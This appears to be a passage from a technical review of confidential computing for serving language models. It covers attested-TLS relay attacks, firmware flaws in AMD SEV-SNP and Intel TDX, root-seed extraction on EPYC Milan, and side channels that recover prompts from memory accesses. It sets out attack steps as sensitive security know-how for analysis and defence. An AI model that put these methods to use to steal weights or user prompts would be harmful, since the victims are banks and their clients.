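In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the client to another TEE, anywhere in the world, that runs the same software. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) showed that several protocols allow this because they replace the usual certificate with the attestation report, so the client no longer checks the server's name. One of these protocols is RA-TLS, which Chrapek and colleagues recommend for the last step of their flow. Diversion does little damage if the other TEE is sound, but an attacker who has broken into one TEE anywhere can send everybody's connections to it.

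Chrapek and colleagues' flow partly avoids this because the bank also gives its server a certificate. The client has to check both the certificate and the attestation report, and make sure that they belong to the same machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they come from different endpoints.

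The other attack is a relay, in which the client checks a report from a genuine TEE but sends its data to another machine. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, each of which puts something different in the report's free field. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for possible attacks, and found that all seven fail.

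| Method | What goes in the free field | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's first TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| 2 | A separate nonce for the attestation | No product named |
| 3 | The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | No product named |
| 4 | The server's public key | No product named |
| 5 | The attestation nonce and the early exporter | No product named |
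| 6 | The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| 7 | The attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier version of a draft internet standard that its authors withdrew in July 2026 |

Against method 6, the most common in practice, the attack works like this.

1. The client sends its nonce. The attacker controls the network and intercepts the message.
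2. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine TEE and passes on the nonce.
3. The TEE returns a report that covers the nonce and the TEE's public key.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the client, and completes the client's handshake by signing it with the TEE's private key, which the attacker has stolen.
5. The client's checks all succeed, and it sends its prompt to the attacker.

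The attacker has one connection to the client and another to the TEE, each with its own shared secret, say 2 with the client and 18 with the TEE. The nonce and the public key are the same on both connections, so a report that covers only these looks right to the client. If the report also covered the shared secret, the TEE would sign a report containing 18, the client would expect 2, and the attack would fail. None of the seven methods includes such a secret, not even the early exporter, which depends only on the client's first message.

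### How serious is the flaw?

Step 4 requires a stolen key, which is hard to get. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker would have to extract the key through physical access, a side channel or a related attack on the processor. The entry covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, though other products have the same weakness. Cocos AI generates a new key for each connection after the nonce arrives, so an attacker also has to steal it while the client is waiting.

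An attacker who can read a TLS key inside a TEE can often read the prompts too, and then has little need for a relay. But keys are often easier to steal than other data, because cryptographic software processes them in regular patterns that side channels expose. A key may also leak without a break-in if someone outside the TEE supplied it or if the random numbers were poor. With method 1, the attacker doesn't need to steal a key, because the report covers only a number that anyone can pass on, not a key.

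The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several well-known attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison isn't very convincing. Two of the hardware attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, have no score because they have no entry in the vulnerability catalogue, and both require physical access, which vendors exclude from the threats they promise to protect against. A low or missing score may therefore reflect what vendors promise more than the damage an attack can do.

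In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that one way of binding a report to a connection is broken, while the hardware and its signatures are not. Although Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a rival design, the argument seems right. The chip accurately reports what it is running, but the client draws a false conclusion about who is at the other end of the connection.

### Replies and repairs

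The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. The table gives the position in September 2026, according to Sardar and colleagues.

| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and published an advisory in March. No patch existed then, but the researchers no longer list it among the products that remain vulnerable. |
| Contrast | Published an advisory in July. Still vulnerable. |
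| Meta's Private Processing | Changed from method 1 to method 6. Still vulnerable. |
| Consortium prototype | Declared vulnerable and archived in July. |
| Privasys, a maker of attested TLS software | Moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. |

One proposed fix keeps the report in the handshake but changes the server's signature so that it depends on keys derived from the shared secret. This is difficult politically as well as technically, because the IETF, which writes internet standards, has told its attestation working group not to modify TLS's existing messages.

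The other repair is to attest after the handshake. The client and server set up an ordinary TLS connection, derive a value from its secrets, and put that value in the attestation report. The client sends nothing confidential until the report has passed verification. Sardar says Google, Microsoft and the confidential-computing product SCONE already do this. This method also lets the client ask for new reports during a long connection, and it needs no change to TLS.

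Supporters of attestation during the handshake say it saves a round trip between client and server. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems found that setting up a connection and producing a report took about 140 milliseconds on AMD and 1,020 on Intel, and that checking the Intel report took another 340. A basic connection to a nearby machine took under 2 milliseconds. One extra round trip is therefore negligible inside a data centre, though it could be noticeable between continents.

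Sardar co-wrote one of the competing proposals for attestation after the handshake, so he isn't neutral about which standard should win. But the case against the seven methods doesn't depend on his judgement, because the ProVerif models are public and Cocos AI accepted the result. A rival draft, the IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), keeps attestation during the handshake but has added a later stage for repeated checks. Sardar and colleagues concede that this later stage may stop relays, but say it makes the earlier one pointless.

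Tying the report to the connection doesn't stop an attacker from diverting the client to a stolen server, because a TEE on that server can also produce a properly bound report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so the client can check that the TEE belongs to, say, a particular cloud company. The client then has to trust the cloud company again, but only to keep track of its hardware.

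### Load balancers

In large services, the client's connection often ends at a load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers. A load balancer outside the TEE can read every prompt. It can also forward a genuine report from a TEE behind it, and a client that doesn't tie the report to the connection may not notice. The provider has built this relay into its own service, and the relay needs no stolen key if the report isn't tied to the load balancer's own key.

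Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, say that a client needs a guarantee that its secure channel to a TEE ends inside the TEE. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the load balancer forward encrypted traffic without decrypting it, but then it can't route requests by their content. The provider can also run the load balancer in its own TEE and have it attest the servers behind it, which adds code to the trusted computing base. Or the client can encrypt the prompt a second time, with a key that only the model's TEE holds, and let the load balancer remove the outer layer. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page lists a July 2026 draft on attestation through such intermediaries, so a common standard is still some way off.

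### The cloud provider's verifier or an independent one

Cloud providers offer to check reports for their customers. This saves customers from having to fetch certificates, track which firmware versions are safe and keep a list of revoked keys up to date. But the bank would again be trusting the cloud provider, which could approve an unprotected machine.

The bank can run its own verifier, as Cocos AI's users do with a policy file on their own computers. A talk by Kuniyasu Suzaki, listed in Calendify's *Confidential Computing*, describes sample code that checks TEEs on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, using open-source verifiers as well as Microsoft's own service. For a bank protecting an expensive model, the extra work of running its own verifier is probably worth it. A smaller company could use a third-party verifier, so the cloud provider and the verifier would have to collude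 to deceive it.

An independent verifier can only judge the evidence it receives. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (2026) found that the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in the standard attestation process. If the provider's closed firmware starts the CVM, the bank can confirm that the firmware hasn't changed since last week, but it can't check what the firmware does. Before choosing a verifier, the bank should ask the provider for the hardware's original signed report and for boot software that the bank can read and rebuild. If the provider refuses, an independent verifier removes only part of the bank's dependence on the provider.

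## Can control of the host's software alone break the protection?

An attestation report is only as reliable as the firmware that produces it, and that firmware has bugs. Since 2025, researchers have used software alone to get into protected virtual machines on AMD and Intel servers. On one generation of AMD chips, they also extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

### Flaws and exclusions

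Vendors sell TEEs as protection against an attacker who controls the host's software. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), the threat models of TDX and SEV-SNP allow this attacker to control every layer of that software, so if a hypervisor can read a CVM's memory, the product has a flaw. Both vendors exclude attacks in which a technician reads the memory with an interposer.

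The bank loses its model either way, but the vendor usually responds differently in the two cases. A vendor that accepts a flaw as its own gives it a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, releases an update and raises the version number in attestation reports. It may do nothing about an attack that it has excluded from its threat model.

Vendors don't follow this rule strictly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and "falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model", but AMD still released updates against it. Vendors generally exclude side channels too, yet Intel built a defence against one kind into TDX.

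### Fabricked

A modern AMD server processor consists of several small chips joined by an internal network called Infinity Fabric. The network uses routes set at start-up to send each memory request, based on its address, either to main memory or to a device such as a network card. AMD's security processor, the small separate processor that manages SEV-SNP, sets the routes to main memory, and the motherboard's firmware sets the routes to devices. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, because the cloud company or the board's maker controls it.

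In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used the device routes to disable SEV-SNP's table of page owners, which normally keeps the hypervisor from writing to guests' memory.

1. The motherboard firmware is supposed to ask the security processor to lock the routes before the operating system starts. Malicious firmware skips the request, and the security processor didn't check for the lock.
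2. When the host turns on SEV-SNP, the security processor writes the initial table to main memory. The hypervisor first changes the device routes so that they cover the table's addresses.
3. The network applies device routes first when a request comes from the security processor. The writes therefore go to a device that doesn't exist, and disappear.
4. The security processor reports success, although the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there.

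The table also protects its own memory, so a hypervisor that controls the initial version can leave itself permission to keep editing it.

Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated two uses for this. Both involve a record that AMD's security processor keeps for each guest, which includes the guest's measurement and a bit that permits debugging. Debugging gives the host access to all the guest's memory, so customers check that it is off before they send any secrets. Fabricked lets the host switch it on afterwards. The record is encrypted, but overwriting the ciphertext scrambles the block that contains the bit, and half the time the bit comes out as 1, which turns debugging on. Over 1,006 runs, the host needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The guest can't detect any of the attempts.

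The other use is forging attestations. The host starts its own program and replaces that program's measurement with one copied from an honest guest. The reported 100% success rate is for this attack.

On an unpatched server, the nine-step flow that Chrapek and colleagues recommend would have run without an error and still exposed the bank's model to the host. With the debugging trick, the host waits until the bank has sent its key, then reads or changes the weights and the clients' prompts in memory. With a forged report, the bank sends the key to the host's own program. A GPU TEE wouldn't help, because it is only as secure as the CVM it is attached to.

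The attacker does have to install modified firmware. Some motherboards won't start firmware that their manufacturer hasn't signed. This check would stop an outsider who had broken into the hypervisor, and probably many rogue administrators too. It wouldn't stop a dishonest cloud company, since large ones often have their own custom boards and SEV-SNP itself doesn't check the firmware's signature.

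Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on the flaw (CVE-2025-54510), mentions "some Zen 5-based products" in its description but also lists updates for the Zen 3 and Zen 4 server lines. It is safer for owners of the older chips to assume that they need the update too.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD released firmware for its main server lines between 26 November and 15 December, and published the bulletin on 14 April 2026, when the embedded version of its newest server chip still had no fix. The researchers had proposed that the security processor check the lock, or set it itself, and then recheck where its critical data is located.

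AMD rated the severity of the flaw at 5.9 out of 10. The rating includes a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with an attack that decrypts a guest's memory.

Fabricked is one of several such flaws. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* covers an earlier one, from October 2025, that let an administrator write to the same table while the security processor was setting it up. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) again misrouted memory requests, this time to make the security processor write values the attacker chose. AMD (2026) disclosed two more missing locks in May, one of which could let a host administrator run code on the security processor. AMD lets untrusted firmware configure much of the machine and relies on the security processor to catch dangerous settings, so any setting the processor doesn't check may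 give an attacker a way in.

### The root seed on EPYC Milan

Fabricked lets the host misreport which program is running, but the security processor still signs with the key for its real firmware version. A bank that requires the patched version will therefore reject the forged report. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) removed this safeguard on EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), AMD's first generation with SEV-SNP.

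Each chip derives the secrets behind these keys from a root seed. In simplified form:

*s*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *s*ₙ₋₁ = H(*s*ₙ)

H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version *n* receives the secret *s*ₙ and derives its signing key from it. Anyone who has *s*₅ can compute *s*₄ but not *s*₆. So if attackers steal *s*₅, AMD can fix the vulnerability and release the fix as version 6, and customers can refuse anything older. Every update restores trust unless someone learns the root seed. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for any version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

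Shen and Qin extracted the seed in two stages, which they call MilanLaunchy and BadFuse. MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the security processor. Milan's boot code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result, so an attacker who substitutes the decryption key can change what the processor runs. AMD disclosed this weakness in 2021. The boot code is permanently built into the chip, so AMD changed the firmware instead and raised its version number. An attacker can still reinstall the old firmware and take it over, but gets only the old version's secret. Shen and Qin agree that this containment was sound within its limits.

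BadFuse breaks the containment. The chip stores the seed in fuses, tiny switches that can go from 0 to 1 but never back. The hardware stops firmware from reading these fuses after the earliest stage of start-up, but it doesn't stop firmware from burning them. Burning a fuse that is already 1 has no effect, so the attacker can burn one fuse, restart the machine and see whether the signing key has changed. If a chip's seed began 101, burning the first fuse would leave the key unchanged, burning the second would change it, and burning the third would leave the new key unchanged. After 256 rounds the attacker knows the whole original seed, although the process has destroyed the chip's own copy.

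The attacker can also take a shorter route by burning the fingerprint of their own public key into another set of fuses. The chip then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed, and firmware labelled version 255 receives the root seed directly.

The attacker doesn't need physical access to the server, since its remote management controller can install the firmware. With the seed, the attacker can sign a false report that the bank's loader is running in a TEE with the latest firmware, when an ordinary program is running without protection. The bank then sends its key to that program and loses the weights. Clients who check the attestation themselves also send their prompts to it. The seed doesn't decrypt the memory of a genuine CVM, but a host could run old firmware, report the newest version, and break into the CVM through a known vulnerability in the old one.

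Each chip has its own seed, so stealing one doesn't compromise every Milan server. But a hostile host chooses which chip's report to send, so one stolen seed is enough to break the protection unless the bank accepts reports only from chips on a list it trusts.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage "a legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. That is true only while the server keeps its modern firmware, and a hostile host can put the old firmware back. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April 2026. AMD answered three weeks later that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. This isn't a good answer, because the 2021 fix works only if someone who controls the old firmware can't reach the root seed, and BadFuse shows that they can.

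Shen and Qin suggest blocking writes to the fuses, turning on the chip's error checks for the seed, which AMD left disabled, and dropping support for custom public keys. These measures would mostly help future chips, because they involve the hardware or the permanent boot code. For now, the bank's best remedy is to refuse reports from Milan processors, and it probably should if its model is valuable.

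MilanLaunchy doesn't work on Zen 4 or Zen 5, where the boot code also checks the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it isn't known whether the newer chips protect their fuses better. If they don't, any other way of running code on the security processor early enough could expose their seeds too.

### Two attacks on Intel TDX

In 2025, Google and Intel jointly examined the TDX module, Intel's counterpart to AMD's security firmware. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. The worst, CVE-2025-30513, gave the host complete access to a guest.

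The flaw was in migration, which cloud companies use to move a running guest to another machine during maintenance. The TDX module encrypts the guest on the first machine and restores it on the second, so neither hypervisor should be able to read its contents. While restoring the guest, the module checks that its settings don't allow debugging. But the host could interrupt the process after this check and switch debugging on by calling a function meant for creating new guests. The module then continued without checking again. The host could read the key that protected the migration and use it to decrypt the guest's memory.

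A single server could act as both the source and the destination of the migration. The host could therefore have waited until the bank's model had passed attestation and served clients for weeks, then pretended to move it and obtained both the weights and the prompts. The attack worked only on guests that allowed migration, a setting that customers can see in the attestation report.

Intel fixed this by giving a half-imported guest its own status, in which the other function cannot run. It shipped corrected modules between September and December 2025, and the flaw became public on 10 February 2026. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the five vulnerabilities against its customers.

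Version 1.5 of the module is 34,862 lines longer than version 1.0, and its main additions are migration and support for virtual machines inside a protected guest. An earlier review by Microsoft and Intel found six vulnerabilities in version 1.5, three of which let an attacker forge attestation data or take over the whole module. Features that make confidential machines easier for a cloud company to manage also enlarge the trusted computing base, so a bank that doesn't need migration should switch it off.

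*TDXploit* is a different sort of attack, because it leaves the isolation intact and works through a side channel. A host can learn a lot by single-stepping a guest, which means interrupting it after every instruction to see what that instruction did. Intel included a defence against this in TDX, and strengthened it in version 1.5.06 after *TDXdown* got past it. In August 2025, *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues) got past the stronger defence too. The attack uses a second guest, controlled by the attacker, to work out the defence's internal state, then predicts and steers its behaviour. It single-steps with more than 99.99% accuracy, which is better than the researchers could do with no defence at all.

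Rauscher and colleagues also found a way to watch which parts of memory a guest was using, and recovered an AES key after observing 8,986 encryptions. This method is impractical for copying billions of weights, but the host already has the encrypted model file and needs only its 16- or 32-byte key to read it. A stolen key for the clients' connections could expose prompts in the same way. The AES software they attacked looks values up in tables. Modern software usually uses the processor's built-in AES instructions instead, so this particular attack wouldn't work everywhere. Rauscher and colleagues conclude that TDX needs further defences against single-stepping and side channels.

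### Do patches and version numbers restore trust?

The vendors' reasonable reply to most of this is that they fix the flaws researchers find, often with the vendor's help, and that customers can confirm a fix from a version number in the attestation report. AMD made this point about CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that let a host administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025) gives the dates for that flaw, and the table compares it with the newer flaws.

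| Flaw | Found or reported | Vendor's fix | Made public | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode | 25 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 | Whether the fix is active |
| Fabricked | 3 August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 | Firmware version |
| TDX migration | Mid-2025 | September to December 2025 | 10 February 2026 | Whether migration is off, and later the module version |
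| Milan root seed | 8 April 2026 | None | May 2026 | Only the processor's generation |

In the first three cases the vendor had a fix before the flaw became public. Customers of an ordinary cloud service usually can't tell whether the host has installed an update, so being able to check is an improvement. These attacks also take expertise and weeks or months of preparation, while an administrator can read the memory of an unprotected virtual machine with standard tools.

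But a version number shows only that the firmware has the fixes released so far. A vulnerable server could run the latest firmware and produce a valid report from the time the flaw first existed until nearly four months after Schlüter and colleagues contacted AMD in August 2025.

For four months after the fix came out, customers had no public reason to insist on it. Intel's customers had a similar problem. Swidowski and colleagues say Intel would wait until the flaw was public to start the process that lets customers verify the update. That was at least a month after the last corrected modules shipped and up to five months after the first.

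The cloud company may know about a flaw before its customers do, because it has to install the update. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward when the cloud company is also the suspected attacker. They told only AMD and left AMD to inform everyone else.

The dates in the table make the vendors' fixes look a little faster than they are. After AMD releases firmware, server makers have to adapt it and the cloud company has to install it. AMD's own packages can also lag. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists new microcode from 14 July 2025 for a different flaw, but the full firmware package for one server line came out on 15 December.

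Delays like these matter more for a model than for many other secrets. A bank can replace a stolen password or encryption key once the server has been updated, but it can't make stolen weights or client prompts secret again. Retraining the model would be expensive and wouldn't make the stolen copy any less useful. The bank can keep its weights secret only if the server never has a flaw that the host knows how to exploit while the model is on it.

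The bank can shorten its exposure by raising its minimum firmware version on the day a vendor releases new security firmware, without waiting for an explanation, and by refusing to send keys to any server running an older version. It should also replace its keys after each serious update. This is probably enough if its main worry is a rogue administrator at an otherwise honest cloud company. A developer that places a frontier model with a host willing to spend months looking for another attack like Fabricked should expect a TEE to delay theft, but shouldn't count on it to prevent it.

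## What can the host learn about prompts and weights without breaking the encryption?

A fully patched TEE still leaks information, because the host can watch how the guest uses memory, disk and processor time. In 2026 two research groups showed that this is enough to read users' prompts to language models running inside Intel TDX virtual machines. Neither group decrypted anything, and the attacks wouldn't have shown up in an attestation report.

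### Watching memory from outside

Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The host can mark one of the guest's pages as unavailable. When the guest next tries to use that page, the processor pauses the guest and reports the page's address to the host, an event called a page fault. Cloud companies use page faults for legitimate purposes, such as moving a guest to another machine. But a hostile host can block pages, record each fault, unblock the page and let the guest continue. This gives the host a list of the pages the guest used, in order, without their contents.

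Researchers first used page faults against SGX in 2015. TDX doesn't let the host edit the tables that control a guest's pages, but Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues found in *TDXRay* that the host can get the same effect by having the TDX module block and unblock pages. They also tracked the guest's memory use more finely through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data in 64-byte lines. If the host tries to read a guest's memory, TDX returns only zeros, but the attempt takes a different amount of time when the line is in the cache, so the host can tell which part of a page the guest has just used.

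Storage leaks information in a similar way. The guest's virtual disk belongs to the host, so the host sees which blocks the guest reads and when, even if the guest has encrypted them.

How much the host learns from memory page accesses depends on the program. If a hospital's program keeps its notes on each disease on a separate page, a host that sees which page the program opens learns the patient's diagnosis. The accesses would not reveal the diagnosis if the program read every page for every patient.

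Most of a language model's computation is safe because multiplying by a weight matrix normally means reading all the weights, whatever the prompt. Leaks occur where the software looks something up in a table or skips unnecessary work.

### Reading prompts from skipped neurons

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked PowerInfer, a program for running language models on limited hardware. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each produce one number for every token. In some models, most of these numbers are zero. The next step multiplies each neuron's number by that neuron's own set of weights and adds up the results, so a neuron at zero contributes nothing. PowerInfer saves time by not reading the weights of those neurons. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it means that which weights are read depends on the text.

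In four of the five models that Jo and colleagues tested, each neuron's skippable weights take up 8,192 bytes, or two whole memory pages. A page fault can therefore show whether a particular neuron was active. The attack has four stages.

1. The host finds the weights in the guest's memory. The attacker has a copy of the same public model, so they know which disk blocks hold which neurons. When the guest reads those blocks, page faults show where it puts them.
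2. The attacker picks about 100 neurons in the first layer whose on-off patterns, taken together, best distinguish one token from another. The first layer is the most useful because later layers mix in more of the surrounding text.
3. As the model processes each token of the prompt and the answer, the host records which of these neurons are active.
4. Later, on another computer, the attacker works out which tokens would have produced the recorded patterns.

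Jo and colleagues tested models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on airline reviews, medical and legal text, and other prompts. When the attack watched 100 neurons, the recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how closely the word sequences in two texts match, with 1 being a perfect match. The attack slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%, which a customer could easily attribute to a busy server. Watching every neuron in the first layer would have slowed it by 33–114%.

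The attacker needs the weights of the base model, so the bank, which fine-tuned a public model, is more exposed to this attack than a company whose model is secret from the start. The attacker doesn't need the bank's private changes if these are a small LoRA adapter. When Jo and colleagues added an adapter that the attacker didn't have, four of the five models still scored at least 0.98 with 200 neurons. The fifth, Meta's older OPT model, reached only 0.91 with 400.

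The attack also requires the server to skip inactive neurons, and in many models almost no neurons output exactly zero. To attack Llama 2 and Gemma, the researchers first changed the software to set the weaker half of the neurons' outputs to zero. A bank that runs such a model with ordinary software isn't exposed to this attack.

The test also assumed that each user has a separate CVM and that the model runs on the main processor. Some systems instead run the most active neurons on a GPU, where the host can't observe them. When only the less active half was visible, the attack still recovered the text perfectly from three models with 50 neurons each. It reached 0.90 on a fourth with 400 neurons and failed almost completely on OPT.

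### How 100 neurons can identify a word

If a neuron is active for a fraction *p* of tokens, seeing whether it is on or off gives, on average, this many bits of information:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

One bit distinguishes two equally likely options. Observing a neuron that is nearly always off reveals much less than one bit, because the observer could usually have guessed its state. In the models with naturally inactive neurons, the average neuron was active for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model.

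| Share of tokens for which a neuron is active | Bits from one neuron | Most that 100 such neurons can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1.48% | 0.11 | 11 |
| 25.65% | 0.82 | 82 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |

Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. The totals in the last column assume that the neurons are independent. Real neurons often switch on together, so together they give less information, but the attacker picks neurons that are more informative than average.

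At the low end, 100 average neurons don't give the host enough information to identify a token. Eleven bits divide 128,000 tokens into about 2,000 groups of roughly 60, and the host can't distinguish tokens within a group.

The attacker uses the model's own predictions to decide which tokens to test first. They recover the text from left to right, so they already have the words before each new token. They give those words to their own copy of the model, which ranks every possible next token by probability. They then test the tokens in that order and accept the first one whose pattern matches.

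Suppose the attacker has recovered "Please move the money to my" and watches only four neurons, which show the pattern 0110 for the next word.

| Next word | Model's probability | Pattern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings | 35% | 1100 | No match |
| checking | 20% | 0110 | Match, so the attacker stops here |
| wife's | 5% | 0011 | Not tested |
| violin | Under 0.001% | 0110 | Not tested |

The neurons can't distinguish "checking" from "violin", but the model's predictions make the choice easy.

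This method goes wrong when the true word is less likely than another word with the same pattern. With 40 neurons, Jo and colleagues recovered a question about 19 April 1984 as one about 19 April 2001, with the rest of the exchange correct. Dates, names and amounts are hard to predict from context, so mistakes are likely to occur in them. These details are often what a thief wants most, and recovered text can have a high BLEU score despite a few such mistakes. Watching more neurons reduces the errors, and with 100 the recovery was close to perfect.

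### Table lookups before and after the model runs

The attack by Hornetz and colleagues is a bigger worry for most services because it doesn't depend on an unusual way of running the model. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. Each entry stays at the same location in memory until the program restarts, so the locations the tokenizer reads reveal the text.

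The host first sends its own prompts to learn where each token's entry is. This took about six hours for the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.2. After that, the host can recover another user's prompt from a single pass through the tokenizer, using a small language model to clean up the result.

Hornetz and colleagues recovered 287 of 500 questions exactly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. They also tried 500 invented customer profiles and recovered the full card number, expiry date and security code in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

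The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. A company that fine-tunes a public model usually keeps the public vocabulary, so encrypting the weights doesn't help. A bank can make the first stage harder by accepting prompts only from its clients, but a dishonest administrator could open an account.

The model then does another lookup, using each token's number to find its row in the embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary program on the same computer could detect these lookups through the cache, without administrator rights. The recovered answers had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the originals, and the recovered prompts 17.3%. Prompts were harder to recover because the model processes all their tokens together, so the attacker had to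 use another language model to guess the order.

Gao and colleagues did not test a TEE, and their method needs memory that the two programs share, which a guest's private memory rules out. But a hostile host can use page faults instead. In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, a row of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each fills 8,192 bytes, so page faults would probably reveal which row the model looked up if the lookup happens on the main processor. Jo and colleagues assumed that their target had already closed this leak.

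Answers also go through a lookup when the software turns the model's output numbers back into text. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) used this lookup to recover the meaning of answers from models on ordinary laptops and desktops. Here too, one program attacked another outside a TEE, but Hornetz and colleagues think their method would extend to answers inside TDX.

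### What leaks about the weights

Weights are harder to steal through memory access patterns than prompts, because ordinary software reads all the weights on every run. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an exception. An activation function turns a neuron's total into its output, and the code for some of these functions uses different memory pages depending on the total. The researchers watched which pages the code used in an SGX enclave and worked out the weights from them.

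Earlier attacks needed around 100 queries for each weight, and the paper reports that its attack needs fewer. But even one query per weight would mean seven billion queries for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the attack looks like a threat to small networks rather than language models.

In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues targeted model weights using ciphertext that the hypervisor could read on AMD SEV machines at the time. While a model ran, they recorded each write that left the ciphertext unchanged, which under deterministic encryption means the value stayed the same. They fed this record to a neural network they had trained to produce weights for a substitute model.

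The attacker needed to know only the model's type of input, such as chest X-rays, and its type of task. The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, and the substitutes scored 77–97% on the original models' tasks.

The substitutes do the same job as the original, but their weights aren't copies. This is still a serious loss for a company whose model makes one kind of diagnosis. However, the tests covered models that sort inputs into categories or predict a number. For each category, the attacker observes one run of the victim model and builds one substitute. A language model chooses among perhaps 128,000 tokens at every step, so there is no obvious way to extend the attack to it.

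Host software also can't mount this attack on TDX, or on AMD machines that hide their ciphertext.

Stealing the key to the encrypted model file, with an attack like *TDXploit*, remains a more practical way to copy a language model. Hornetz and colleagues also tested their tools on table-based AES software. Their two best methods reliably recovered part of a key in under a fifth of a second. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disables this code by default, so a bank can avoid the problem by keeping that default.

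### What remains visible with a GPU TEE

A GPU TEE closes some of these leaks. The host can't see which parts of the GPU's own memory the model uses, so it can't tell which neurons or embeddings the model is using there. The H100 therefore looks better than a processor TEE at hiding memory accesses, although Chrapek and colleagues recommended the processor TEE for small models with the strictest security needs.

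Running the model on a GPU doesn't protect the tokenizer, which normally stays on the CPU. Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack with everything running on the CPU, but they expect it to work just as well when the model runs on a GPU.

The host also sees when data moves between processor and GPU, and how much. Gu and colleagues found such leaks on an H100, but didn't try to recover text from them. The host could probably at least estimate the length of an answer, because the model produces one token at a time.

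Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, showed that the length of a victim's answer can leak to another customer who uses a different GPU in the same server and has no special privileges. The attacker repeatedly timed reads of their own memory, which slowed down while the victim's GPU was writing to main memory. Longer answers came with longer slowdowns, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

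For models that give short refusals, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. Knowing that a particular customer's request was refused could be damaging even without the text of the request.

The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs. It works only when the GPU keeps writing to main memory, as it does when a model is too large for the GPU alone. One common production set-up, which sends data in short bursts, leaked too little to exploit.

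None of these experiments attacked a GPU TEE. Confidential mode encrypts the transfers and sends them through staging buffers, which could make the timing signal weaker or stronger. A hostile host can observe much more than the customer in Song and colleagues' study, so the lack of a published result is poor evidence of safety. It is also unclear how much the host can learn from mixture-of-experts models. If some of their sub-networks run on the main processor, the choice of sub-network for each token could leak just as skipped neurons do.

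The two TDX attacks don't cover AMD's SEV-SNP either, but it also lets the hypervisor watch page accesses, so similar attacks would probably work there. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, lists side channels during text generation among six open problems.

### Defences and their costs

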